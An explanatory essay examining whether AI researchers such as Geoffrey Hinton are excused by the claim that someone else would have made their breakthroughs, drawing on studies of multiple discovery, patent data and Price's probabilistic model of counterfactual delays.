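# Would AI breakthroughs have happened anyway, and does that excuse the people who made them?

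## The claim that someone else would have done it

The replaceability argument is the claim that a person who contributed to something harmful did no wrong, or less wrong, because someone else would have made the same contribution. Its best-known statement in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has worked since 1972 on neural networks, the mathematical systems behind today's chatbots, which learn skills by analysing data. In an interview published by The New York Times (2023) on 1 May 2023, he said, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He called this "the normal excuse" and said he consoled himself with it.

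Hinton had just resigned from Google and wanted to warn people about the technology. He said that part of him now regretted his life's work. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto had built a neural network that learned to identify common objects in photographs. Google paid $44 million for their company, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later became chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. When people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. By 2023 he had stopped saying this. It had explained why a scientist does the work, whereas the claim that someone else would have done it is about what difference the work made.

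When Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, asked Hinton whether he regretted his role, he said that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two", because many other people were working on similar ideas. He contrasted himself with Newton and Einstein, whose absence he said would have delayed things a lot. In January 2026 he told the BBC programme Newsnight that he would not undo his work, since AI would have come without him and he had perhaps sped it up "by a week or so", according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of the interview. NDTV reported that he also told the programme it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something now so dangerous.

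Hinton also defends himself by saying that he did not see the danger. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that at a press conference in Stockholm, days before he received the Nobel Prize in Physics, he said he had no "guilty regret", the kind people feel when they did something they knew at the time they should not do. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, though he wished he had thought about safety earlier. Neither this defence nor the claim that someone else would have done his work depends on the other.

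The argument doesn't require optimism about AI either. Hinton told Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, that people might turn out to have been better off never developing the technology. He can believe that and still believe that his own absence would have prevented almost none of the harm.

### What people contribute to a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 and no longer is. Building such a model takes algorithms, computing power and data.

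The algorithms are the network's design and the procedure by which it learns. Hinton explains in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded by the Nobel Prize organisation in December 2024, that people write a program telling a simulated network how to learn, and the network then extracts its structure from the data. A language model, for instance, repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce its error. Computing power limits how many adjustments a developer can make and how large the network can be. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and Hinton told Newsnight that large companies are together spending something like a trillion dollars on them. The data are the texts, images and videos from which the network learns.

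Developers can substitute these inputs for one another to some extent. A better algorithm may let a company reach the same ability with fewer chips, and more chips can sometimes make up for an older algorithm. So even if an idea is missing, a company may be able to build a frontier model before anyone discovers it.

A frontier AI breakthrough is a new method or result that lets the most capable AI systems do more, or do the same things at a much lower cost. Besides the inventor, the contributors include the engineers who make the method work on thousands of chips at once, the managers who decide which projects get those chips and when the product is released, and the funders. Safety researchers also contribute, even those who work only on making models less dangerous, because a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell.

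People who don't build AI models may also bear some responsibility. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, the software designer Matuschak (2023) wondered whether he made AI risk worse by designing systems around other people's models, or even by talking publicly about the models' potential. Some contributors are easier to replace than others. Another investor could supply the same money, but if one researcher drops an unfashionable idea, there may be nobody else to pursue it.

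### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the replaceability argument runs as follows.

1. Someone else would have made the breakthrough.
2. They would have made it soon.
3. The frontier system that depends on it would have arrived at about the same date.
4. The substitute would have been no better than the actual contributor.
5. So the contributor made no difference for the worse.
6. Whoever makes no such difference does no wrong, or less wrong.

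Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without a given act or person. Nobody can observe that directly, but there is indirect evidence, and a few terms help in interpreting it.

The natural evidence for premise 1 is how often two or more people or teams make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called such discoveries "multiples", and those made only once "singletons". A singleton does not prove that its discoverer was irreplaceable, because other researchers usually stop looking once they have read the answer.

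Premise 2 adds a claim about time. The backup rate is the chance each year that someone else would make a discovery if its actual discoverer had not. If that chance stays at 20 percent a year, the average wait is five years. This wait is a counterfactual delay, which is how much later a discovery or system would have arrived without a given contributor. So it can be true that someone else would have done it and that they would have taken years.

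Premise 3 is about how much a delay in one idea would delay the frontier system. The pass-through is the share of the idea's delay that carries over to the system. If an idea would have come two years late and the pass-through is a quarter, the system arrives six months late. If chips were the bottleneck anyway, the pass-through is zero and the system arrives on time.

Hinton's "week or two" is a figure for AI as a whole, so it bears on premise 3, and it fits awkwardly with what he has said about his early career. In the Nobel interview he recalls that almost everybody in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, and that AI journals basically refused to publish work on them. He told Zhao that perhaps a hundred people worldwide were working on such ideas 20 or 40 years ago. In a field that small and unpopular, few others could have done the work in his place. He says that neither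 he nor his collaborator Terry Sejnowski would have had the theory of the Boltzmann machine, an early network that learns from examples and part of the reason for his Nobel, without the other. The host of *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), a podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, goes much further and thinks that AI as we know it might not exist without Hinton.

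Even if the backup rate for the idea was low, the technology might have been delayed only briefly. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton said that researchers no longer use Boltzmann machines in the way he did. The machines were useful because they persuaded people that deep neural networks (those with many layers) could work, and between 2006 and 2011 students in the laboratories of two other pioneers, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, were using them as well. Perhaps faster computers would have persuaded everyone a little later. But Hinton offers no calculation for his estimate of a fortnight, which looks too short for the loss of a leading figure from a group of a hundred. It is probably safest to read the estimate as a modest way of saying that his absence would have made little difference.

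Premise 4 is easy to overlook. If the person who stepped in would have been more careful, the actual contributor made things worse even though the breakthrough came no sooner, and if that person would have been reckless, the contributor may have done some good. Hinton plainly thinks such differences exist. He told Zhao that Google had behaved fairly responsibly while he was there, and that the heads of some rival companies do not behave responsibly.

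The step to premise 5 depends on what harm is. It holds if an act harms people only when it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, but philosophers dispute that account because of two kinds of case. Suppose two companies release the same dangerous tool on the same day, and either release alone would have done all the damage. That is an overdetermined harm, meaning one with more than one sufficient cause. Now suppose that one company releases the tool and a rival, which would have released its own a week later, drops the project. That is preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and a waiting backup would have produced it otherwise. Most claims that "someone else would have done it" describe preemption. In neither case is the first company's release pivotal, meaning that the outcome would not have occurred without it. Yet in the preemption case, that company clearly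 did the damage.

Premise 6 is a moral claim, so counting rediscoveries can't prove or disprove it. Someone might accept all the facts and still reject the premise on grounds of complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to or participating in a wrong that others carry out. Someone else might accept the premise but be unable to use it as a defense, because the facts of their own case don't support it.

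The reasoning in premise 6 applies to credit as well as blame. Advisers on altruistic careers use it to discount good deeds. They argue that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not added 100 saved lives if another surgeon would have taken the job. Hinton is consistent about this. He told Zhao that stories in science that attribute everything to one person are nearly always nonsense.

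### Replacing an idea, a person, a company or a field

How plausible premise 1 is depends on what we imagine removing. Suppose we remove a single idea, such as the transformer, the network design that Hinton thinks made large language models much easier to train. We then have to ask whether somebody would have found it, or found something different that did the same job. Either would count, because a frontier system only needs a method that works.

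Taking away a researcher removes more than one idea. Without Hinton, Sutskever would not have had him as a teacher, and nobody would have argued for neural networks in his place during the years when, as the journalist Joshua Rothman puts it in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, no one thought the technology would work. But somebody else would have held his university posts and taught their own students. A researcher can therefore matter a good deal even if a rival was close behind on each of their papers. Someone who wrote a paper that nobody else could have written can still matter little if not much depended on it.

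The recent record of AI companies supports the replaceability argument in one way and complicates it in another. By Hinton's account, Google was the first to develop big chatbots and had them working pretty well, but did not release them to the public. Its restraint did not keep chatbots off the market, because other companies released them. But Hinton also told The New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" until Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and that Google was now racing to deploy the same kind of technology. Microsoft could have argued that Google would have done it anyway, but Google's hurry was partly a response to Microsoft. When a competitor's plans depend on what the contributor does, its behaviour afterwards is poor evidence of what it would have done otherwise.

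The claim that someone else would have done it can be true of each researcher without being true of the whole field, because the field has no one else to replace it. Suppose each of the hundred or so early researchers could truthfully say that AI would have come only a week or two later without them. Those delays add up to between two and four years. But if all hundred had chosen other careers, the wait might have been far longer, because each was replaceable only because the other ninety-nine were there.

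Excusing a whole field requires a different claim, either that its members could not have stopped together or that the technology was bound to come whatever they chose. The AI company Mechanize has argued the second in an essay. Hinton has leaned towards the first. In May 2023 he called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune, 2023), and he told CNN that people in China would not stop if people in America did. But he does not seem to treat the field's course as fixed, since in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

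### Justification and excuse

Hinton's word "excuse" has a narrower meaning in moral philosophy and law than in conversation. A justification shows that an act was not wrong, whereas an excuse is a reason to blame someone less for an act that was wrong. A passer-by who smashes a car window to free an overheating child has a justification. If the child turns out to be a lifelike doll, the passer-by has at most an excuse, because there was no one to save.

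Used as a justification, the replaceability argument depends on all six premises in their full strength, including the claim that people do no wrong if they leave things no worse than they would otherwise have been. If it succeeds, the people it covers may continue their work. Used as an excuse, it requires less. A researcher might say that refusing would have been a great sacrifice that achieved little, and that nobody should judge a person harshly for declining to make it. Matuschak recognized that he might be "more or less giving up" his career if he could have no part in designing systems that incorporate the models. Such an excuse can rest on a reasonable belief about what would have happened otherwise, even if that belief later proves mistaken. But the person excused still owes something, such as regret or an effort to repair the damage.

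Hinton's own remarks sound more like an excuse. He consoles himself, and he told Zhao that he does not feel "that guilty", which leaves room for some guilt. He says that he would do the same again given the knowledge he had then. Researchers who join a frontier company now can much more easily believe that somebody else would do the job, since Hinton estimates that hundreds of thousands of people work on the subject. But they would find it much harder to claim that they had not heard the warnings, many of which come from Hinton, so their defence has to rest far more heavily on being replaceable.

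## How often discoveries are made more than once

The replaceability argument assumes that someone else would have made the breakthrough, and the history of science offers many examples that support this. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at a theory of evolution by natural selection. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed for a telephone patent a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in 1922, and Robert Merton had collected 264 by 1961. The longest list is by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who spent a decade searching manually to find 1,434 cases, according to Li, Lin and Wu's *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025). Merton noted that writers had repeatedly discovered the idea of multiple discovery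 itself since at least the early nineteenth century.

A list of discoveries made more than once can't show how often this happens, however long the list is, because the people who compile it don't record discoveries that had only one discoverer. Merton's 264 cases might come from a few hundred discoveries or from a few million. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy concludes only that several people can have the same idea, but that is enough to rule out the view that a great discovery always needs one particular mind.

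The entries are also open to dispute. The management scholar Michaël Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that critics harshly criticized Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what makes two discoveries the same. An entry like "the steamboat" covers many different machines, whereas one that specified the boiler and the paddle wheel might have a single inventor.

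### Rates in ordinary research

To estimate how often discoveries are made more than once, researchers need a sample of discoveries that weren't chosen for having multiple discoverers, and then need to check how many had them. Hagstrom (1974) did this in *Competition in Science* by surveying 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in the spring of 1966. Sixty-three percent said that another scientist had beaten them to a discovery at least once, and 16 percent said that it had happened more than once. Scientists work on many projects over a career, so the risk for each project could still be small.

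Only 1.2 percent of the scientists surveyed said that somebody had already beaten them on their current project. Clancy estimates the risk over a whole project at around 2.5 percent, reasoning that the average respondent was about halfway through. This may be a little low, because scientists who had lost a race and dropped the project would no longer have counted it as current.

Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has records that can be used to check such recollections. Journals require researchers to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, which hides it from competitors until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, searched the deposits for races, in which two or more teams deposited the same or a very similar protein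 before any of them released it. The loser of such a race can't have copied the winner's structure. In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited its own a week later. The Leiden scientists found out about the Irvine structure while a journal was reviewing their paper, and wrote that the position the other team had found was "essentially identical with ours".

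Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races among 67,297 structures from 1999 to 2017. These races involved 3,279 structures, just under 5 percent of the total. The chance that a rival would beat a given team in this way was 2.9 percent, close to the estimate from the 1966 survey.

The replaceability argument, though, depends on how often the first team to make a discovery had another team close behind. Counting every deposit understates this, because many deposits are follow-up work on a protein whose structure has already been solved. Hill and Stein's companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), kept only the first structure of each protein and applied some other restrictions. Of the remaining 20,434 structures, 7 percent had been in a race.

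Even the 7 percent figure leaves out many potential substitutes, because it covers only rivals who had finished. Hill and Stein also looked for teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a competitor beat them. They found 1,778, compared with 979 beaten teams that had deposited a structure and for which they had the same data. Teams that gave up on seeing the winner's paper are still not counted. Hill and Stein also excluded races in which the two releases came less than two weeks apart, because they were studying the effect of coming second, but those near-ties are the clearest examples of multiple discovery.

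Scientists appear to overestimate how often rivals beat them to publication. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely they were to be scooped on a very promising project they had just completed. The average answer was 27 percent. Among comparable projects in the Protein Data Bank, where one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, the figure was 8.1 percent. Only 9 percent of the scientists contacted replied, and some may have counted looser kinds of overlap. Still, the gap is a reason for caution when a researcher says that many other people were about to do the same work.

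Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for multiple discoveries in the vocabulary of evolutionary medicine. They compiled the technical terms in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006 and looked for new ones from 2007 onwards. Of 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197, or 5.6 percent, had appeared in more than one paper in their first year. A new term usually meant that somebody had borrowed a concept from another field, so two papers introducing the same term could mean that two people had independently seen a use for it. But the count would also include terms that one person introduced in two papers, and Clancy thinks the true figure is closer to 2 to 3 percent.

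Bikard identifies shared discoveries by how later papers credit them. If those papers keep citing the same two articles side by side, in the same brackets, the two probably reported the same finding. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and scored them on four measures of similarity, including how close together they were published and whether a journal had printed them back to back. The scores let users decide how similar two papers must be to count as the same discovery.

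Those pairs form a much longer and cleaner list than Merton's, but they don't show how often discoveries are made more than once. Dividing their number by PubMed's 29.3 million papers gives a few hundredths of one percent. But as Clancy explains, the method can detect a pair only if each article has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available, and it is unclear how many of the 29.3 million meet those conditions. The method also misses races in which the winner received nearly all the citations.

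### Rates in patents

Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two parties claimed substantively the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years and finds about one interference decision for every 5,000 successful applications.

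This understates the chance that an invention had a second inventor, because it counts only cases where both inventors finished and applied. An inventor who learned that a rival was ahead had little reason to pay for an application. Patent claims can also be narrow, so two companies may solve the same problem with different devices without their applications interfering. Either device would still have served the public if the other had never existed.

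Rejected applications produce a higher figure. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners had used about 14 percent of them to reject a later application for lack of novelty. Many applicants narrow their claims after such a rejection and get a patent anyway. To estimate how many don't, Clancy uses a separate set of applications, of which 56 percent were rejected for lack of novelty at some point and 32 percent never became patents. Even if every one of those failures was due to a lack of novelty, only 57 percent of the novelty rejections (32 divided by 56) would have prevented a patent. Multiplying 14 percent by 57 percent suggests that inventors reinvented at most 8 percent of patented inventions over about a decade.

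The "at most" applies only to what can be inferred from rejections. The true potential for reinvention could be higher, because an inventor who finds an earlier patent and gives up never files an application. But some of the rejected applicants had probably adapted an invention they already knew about. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that when the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent, the number of later applications that clashed with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent. So secrecy explains some duplication, but most of the clashes must have had another cause.

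Patent lawsuits suggest that people often invent the same thing independently, though they may overstate how often. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites research showing that between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent suits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. This is a share of lawsuits, not of all inventions, and companies seldom sue over a patent that nobody else wants to use.

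### Major inventions

Most papers and patents matter little, while a frontier AI breakthrough matters by definition. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, looked only at inventions that changed history. He took about 190 of them, dating from 1800 to 1970, from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. The timeline's editors choose inventions for their impact, whether or not they had several inventors, so Potter had the denominator that Merton lacked. For each invention he searched for other people who had worked on the same thing, and sorted what he found into three categories:

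- **Descriptions.** Someone else set out a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, long before Bell Labs went to patent its own in 1948, but he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time.
- **Serious efforts.** Someone else tried to make the invention along workable lines. Wilhelm Ostwald attempted to synthesise ammonia using high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.
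- **Successes and near-successes.** Someone else produced a version that worked or came close. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both built jet engines in the 1930s, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55 percent) had a multiple of some kind and 72 (38 percent) had multiple successes or near-successes. The rates varied little between kinds of invention and showed no clear trend over time. Potter reasonably includes descriptions, because they bear on whether somebody else would eventually have made the invention. But Lilienfeld's description of a transistor did not give anyone a transistor to buy, so 72 is the safer number for claiming that a substitute was available.

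It was often hard to judge whether two efforts were independent. Potter tried to exclude efforts derived from someone else's. Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently began his work on vulcanised rubber by reverse-engineering a sample of Charles Goodyear's, and Peter Durand seems only to have taken out an English patent on Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. The case of Werner von Siemens is less clear. He had access to a publication that featured Fyodor Pirotsky's work on electric trams, and apparently nothing more is known. Where historians called two efforts independent, Potter generally trusted them, and he did not exclude an inventor merely for having heard of the others. Including such inventors probably makes his rate too high as a measure of replaceability, since a rival who took up a problem only because the actual inventor had made it look solvable would not have done so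 without that inventor.

Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, makes a stronger claim than Potter. He writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. His individual histories are persuasive. Eight people, including Robert Fulton, developed steamboats in the same period. Sawyer and Man had already developed a light bulb when Thomas Edison found a better filament for it. James Watt contributed a particular kind of steam engine while others were experimenting along similar lines. But "almost all" rests largely on the work of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas, whose lists can't support a claim about proportions. Potter found no second inventor in any of his three categories for 85 of his 190 inventions.

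Lemley is more convincing on why discoveries are made more than once. A new demand, or a sudden fall in the price of a component, prompts many people to work on the same problem at once. They start from the same knowledge, and physics limits which solutions will work. The exceptions, he notes, often began with an accident or a mistake in an experiment, which no competitor could have been planning.

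### Breakthrough papers

Two recent studies use citations to search for multiples among scientific breakthroughs. Li and colleagues begin with the disruption index, a measure of whether an article has replaced the work it built on. Suppose that A later papers cite the article but none of its references, B papers cite both, and C papers cite only the references. The index is then

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C).

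With 100 papers in the first group, 20 in the second and 200 in the third, D is 80/320, or 0.25. Li and colleagues argue that a high D mainly means the article has displaced its own most-cited reference on the same problem. They searched a database of more than 40 million journal articles and selected 12,564 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They then treated articles with the same most-cited reference as a multiple, reasoning that all had replaced the same earlier work. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both built on a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel and reached equivalent results by different routes.

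Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions. Church and Turing are a good example of a multiple discovery, but two papers can replace the same earlier work without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues checked whether highly disruptive papers shared even a broad field, such as molecular biology, with their most-cited reference, which is the work they had supposedly replaced. Sixty-two percent did, about forty times the share expected by chance, and 38 percent did not.

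A shared reference does not prove independence either. In another of their examples, James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix in 1953, as did Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they published. The article's result also cannot be compared with Potter's 55 percent, because it describes how multiples vary in size rather than what share of the 12,564 papers belonged to one.

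*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index can also hide real multiples. In 1964 Peter Higgs published an account of why particles have mass, and cited a paper in which François Englert and Robert Brout had independently proposed the same idea. Later physicists often cite both papers. Because Englert and Brout's paper is among Higgs's references, the index counts those physicists as still relying on older work, and that single citation lowers Higgs's score from 0.28 to −0.27. A search limited to scores above 0.2 would miss his paper. It would also miss the paper that introduced the transformer, which scores only 0.03 even though Li and colleagues list it among the ten breakthroughs that scientists most often nominated in a survey.

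Kim and colleagues proposed a different method, modelled on the way language models represent words. They trained a program to give each paper two lists of numbers, one for the research it drew on and one for the research that later drew on it. If two papers have nearly the same second list, later scientists have used them in nearly the same way. Among 332,518 physics papers, they paired those that came out in the same year and were each other's closest match, which gave 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked the 80 papers that had more than 300 citations. Thirty-four were independent discoveries that acknowledged the other team's work. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications, and the remaining 16 were not multiples.

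Kim and colleagues count both of the successful groups as simultaneous discoveries, for a success rate of 80 percent. Only the 34 matter here, because a scientist's own companion paper would not have been written without that scientist. The figure of 34 out of 80 measures how often the method's suggestions were right, not the share of important physics papers that had an independent twin, which could be far lower.

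### Why the estimates run from 0.02 to 55 percent

The highest of these rates is more than 2,500 times the lowest. Both can be right, because they measure different things.

| Evidence | What counts as a second discovery | Time allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patent interferences | Another party claims substantively the same invention | While the claims are in dispute | 0.02% |
| Hagstrom | Another scientist publishes first | One research project | 1.2% so far, perhaps 2.5% in all |
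| Hill and Stein | Another team has finished the same or a very similar structure | Usually 2 to 6 months | 2.9% of projects beaten |
| Hill and Stein, first structures only | The same | The same | 7% in a race |
| Painter and colleagues | Another paper introduces the same term | One calendar year | 5.6%, probably too high |
| Patent rejections | A later application fails because the invention exists | About a decade | At most 8% |
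| Potter, successes only | Another version works or nearly works | No fixed limit | 38% |
| Potter, all categories | Another plausible description, effort or success | No fixed limit | 55% |

Much of the gap comes from different definitions. Potter counts the electric telegraph as a multiple because Francisco Salvá Campillo proposed one in 1804 and Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing of the earlier proposal. Two teams that solved the same protein structure 28 years apart would not have counted as being in a race. If Potter had counted only rivals who filed the same design at the patent office within months of each other, he would have kept Bell and Gray, but his total would have fallen steeply.

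Importance explains part of the rest, because scientists can often tell which problems matter, and more of them work on those. Hill and Stein tested this with protein structures. They predicted each structure's citations from what a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They used predicted rather than actual citations because a race might itself attract attention. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. In a separate experiment, they randomly varied how promising a hypothetical project appeared, and researchers from several fields expected more competition for the more promising ones.

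Other evidence supports this. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have had a rival publish their findings first, and Cotropia and Schwartz found that patent examiners were more likely to use valuable patents as grounds for rejecting later applications.

But 60 percent is far less than a factor of 2,500. Even a protein at the 90th percentile is ordinary research compared with the telephone, and interest rises steeply among the most popular proteins. According to Clancy, the top group attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Importance could therefore raise the rate many times over for the greatest inventions, but the protein evidence doesn't extend far enough to show by how much.

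Famous inventions are also better documented. Bell and Gray's dispute led to litigation that cost millions of dollars, and historians have studied it ever since. Nobody has looked as hard for a second inventor of an average patent from the same year. Potter would like to study less prominent inventions but doubts he could, because hardly anyone writes about them. More thorough searching therefore probably explains some of why important inventions seem more likely to have had more than one inventor.

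Whether a particular breakthrough would have happened anyway may also depend on whether people could see its importance in advance. Clancy thinks the main body of scientific knowledge doesn't depend on particular people, because many researchers pursue the ideas they expect to be big. He thinks the discoveries that could easily have been missed are those whose importance became clear only afterwards. Potter offers some weak evidence against this. His list includes inventions such as electrical induction, whose value people recognised only later, and the overall rate of multiple invention was still high. But he did not calculate a separate rate for these inventions, so they may have had far fewer second inventors than the rest.

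Both situations occur in AI. Few people were working on neural networks early in Hinton's career, when they were unpopular, so the low rates from ordinary research are a sensible starting point for that work. Many people are now looking for a method that would make chatbots much cheaper to train, so the rates for major inventions are probably a better guide there.

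## How long the world would otherwise have waited

A second discoverer helps the replaceability argument only if that person would have made the discovery soon. Counting discoveries made independently by more than one person can give a rough idea of the wait, but it matters whether one counts the discoveries or the discoverers.

### Price's apples

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that makes the difference clear. In it, 1,000 blindfolded people each grab an apple at random from a tree that holds 1,000. The apples are possible discoveries and the people are researchers. There is one person per apple on average, but some apples will have several hands on them and others none.

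The chance that one person misses a particular apple is 999/1000, so the chance that all 1,000 miss it is 999/1000 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.368. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent chance events, gives the rest. If the average number of pickers per apple is μ, the chance that exactly k people take hold of a given apple is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

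where e is about 2.718. With μ = 1, nobody touches 368 of the apples, one person holds each of another 368, and two or more people hold each of the remaining 264.

The pickers have therefore made 632 discoveries, of which 264, or 42 percent, are multiples. But only 368 of the 1,000 people have an apple to themselves. The other 632, or 63 percent, have a rival. The second percentage is higher because an apple shared by three people counts as one discovery but three discoverers.

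The same reasoning works for any μ. There are on average μ pickers per apple, and μe^(−μ) of them are alone, so the share of pickers who are alone is e^(−μ) and the share with a rival is 1 − e^(−μ). The second formula also gives the chance that someone else would have made a contributor's discovery, because the pickers choose independently and removing one doesn't change the chance that another reaches for the same apple. A historian who wants to know what share of the discoveries on a list had more than one discoverer would use the 42 percent instead.

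The share of inventors who had a rival can be much higher than the share of inventions with more than one inventor. Potter found that 38 percent of major inventions had multiple successes or near-successes. If inventors were distributed across inventions as in Price's apple model, the average number of inventors per possible invention (μ) would be about 0.89, and about 59 percent of inventors would have had a rival.

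Price's model fits the historical lists quite well. Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts* summarises his 1978 study, which found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per multiple in the lists collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The following year he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. The results favoured chance over the theories that discoveries come when the times are ripe or that they come from genius. In later work he put the probability that nobody makes a given discovery at more than a third, similar to the 368 untouched apples in Price's model.

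But nobody can count the discoveries that haven't been made. Simonton ran six computer simulations with different assumptions, for instance about whether researchers hear of one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but the number of discoveries that nobody made varied between them. A model's good fit to the multiples therefore can't establish how often a discovery would have been missed.

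Li and colleagues compared four collections of multiples, including Merton's and Simonton's own, and found that each had more cases with an unusually large number of discoverers than the Poisson distribution predicts. This is compatible with Simonton's result if most multiples have only two or three discoverers, since a model can predict those well and still underestimate how many have more.

A likely reason for the long tail is that some apples hang lower than others. Suppose the lower half attract an average of 1.9 pickers each and the higher half 0.1, which keeps the overall average at one. The number of unpicked apples rises from 368 to 527, yet 81 percent of pickers have a rival, because nearly all of them pick low apples. Someone who picks a high apple has a rival less than 10 percent of the time. So most discoverers can be replaceable even if a great many discoveries depend on one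 person.

### From a yearly chance to a wait

Price's pickers all reach at once, so his model contains no dates. To get a delay, suppose that the actual discoverer is absent and that other people make the discovery at a constant backup rate λ per year. Divide T years into n short intervals. The chance that nobody makes the discovery in any one interval is about 1 − λT/n, and the chance that nobody makes it in all n is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter this approaches

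P(still missing after T years) = e^(−λT)

Adding up these probabilities over all future years gives an average wait of 1/λ. The median wait is shorter, about 0.69/λ, because a few very long waits pull up the average.

Clancy applies this reasoning to the rates of independent discovery in ordinary research. Suppose a project takes a year and carries a 2 to 3 percent risk that a rival will publish first. If the researcher drops it and the risk stays the same each year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. If the project takes two years, the yearly risk is half as large, and the chance is 74 to 82 percent. For an important idea, he supposes a risk of 10 percent a year, which lowers the chance to 12 percent.

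| Chance of discovery each year | Average wait | Still missing after 5 years | Still missing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 125 years | 96% | 85% |
| 2% | 50 years | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | 33 years | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 10 years | 59% | 12% |
| 50% | 2 years | 3% | Almost 0% |

The top row uses Clancy's estimate that inventors reinvent at most 8 percent of patented inventions over a decade, a figure he hesitates to put much weight on. The table multiplies yearly chances together, as he does. The continuous formula with λ = 0.1 would give 13.5 percent after 20 years instead of 12, because a continuous rate of 0.1 is a yearly chance of slightly less than 10 percent.

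Even the 10 percent row only weakly supports someone's claim that their work made no difference to the timing. In that row, somebody else would very probably have made the discovery within 20 years, but there was a better than even chance that it would have taken more than five.

People can check a claim that the wait would have been very short. Saying that a rival was about a month away implies a backup rate of roughly 12 a year. At that rate, a rival would have a 95 percent chance of finishing within three months, so there should usually be a draft, a notebook or a half-built prototype as evidence.

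### Why the rate is hard to measure

Clancy may overestimate the waits, because publication stops rivals who would otherwise have finished. Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent for protein structures counts only rivals who finished during the two to six months in which a structure usually stayed confidential. If 2.9 percent is the chance of a rival finishing in those months rather than in a whole year, the backup rate is between 6 and 18 percent a year, and the average wait falls from 34 years to between 6 and 17. This correction may go too far, because rival teams often start at about the same time, so more of them would finish in the months around a discovery than at other times.

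Better evidence would come from rediscoveries that publication didn't prevent, which happen when people in different fields don't read one another's work. *Re-inventing Willis* tabulates six mathematical models and statistical patterns that people kept rediscovering. One is the branching process, which describes how something that reproduces, such as a family line, grows or dies out. Bienaymé and Cournot described it in the 1840s, Galton and Watson in the 1870s, and at least four other people or groups between 1922 and 1944. Across the six cases, the first rediscovery came about 12 to 37 years after the original. The average was about 25 years, which corresponds to a backup rate of 4 percent a year. The real average for ideas of this kind is probably longer, because the table leaves out any that nobody has rediscovered.

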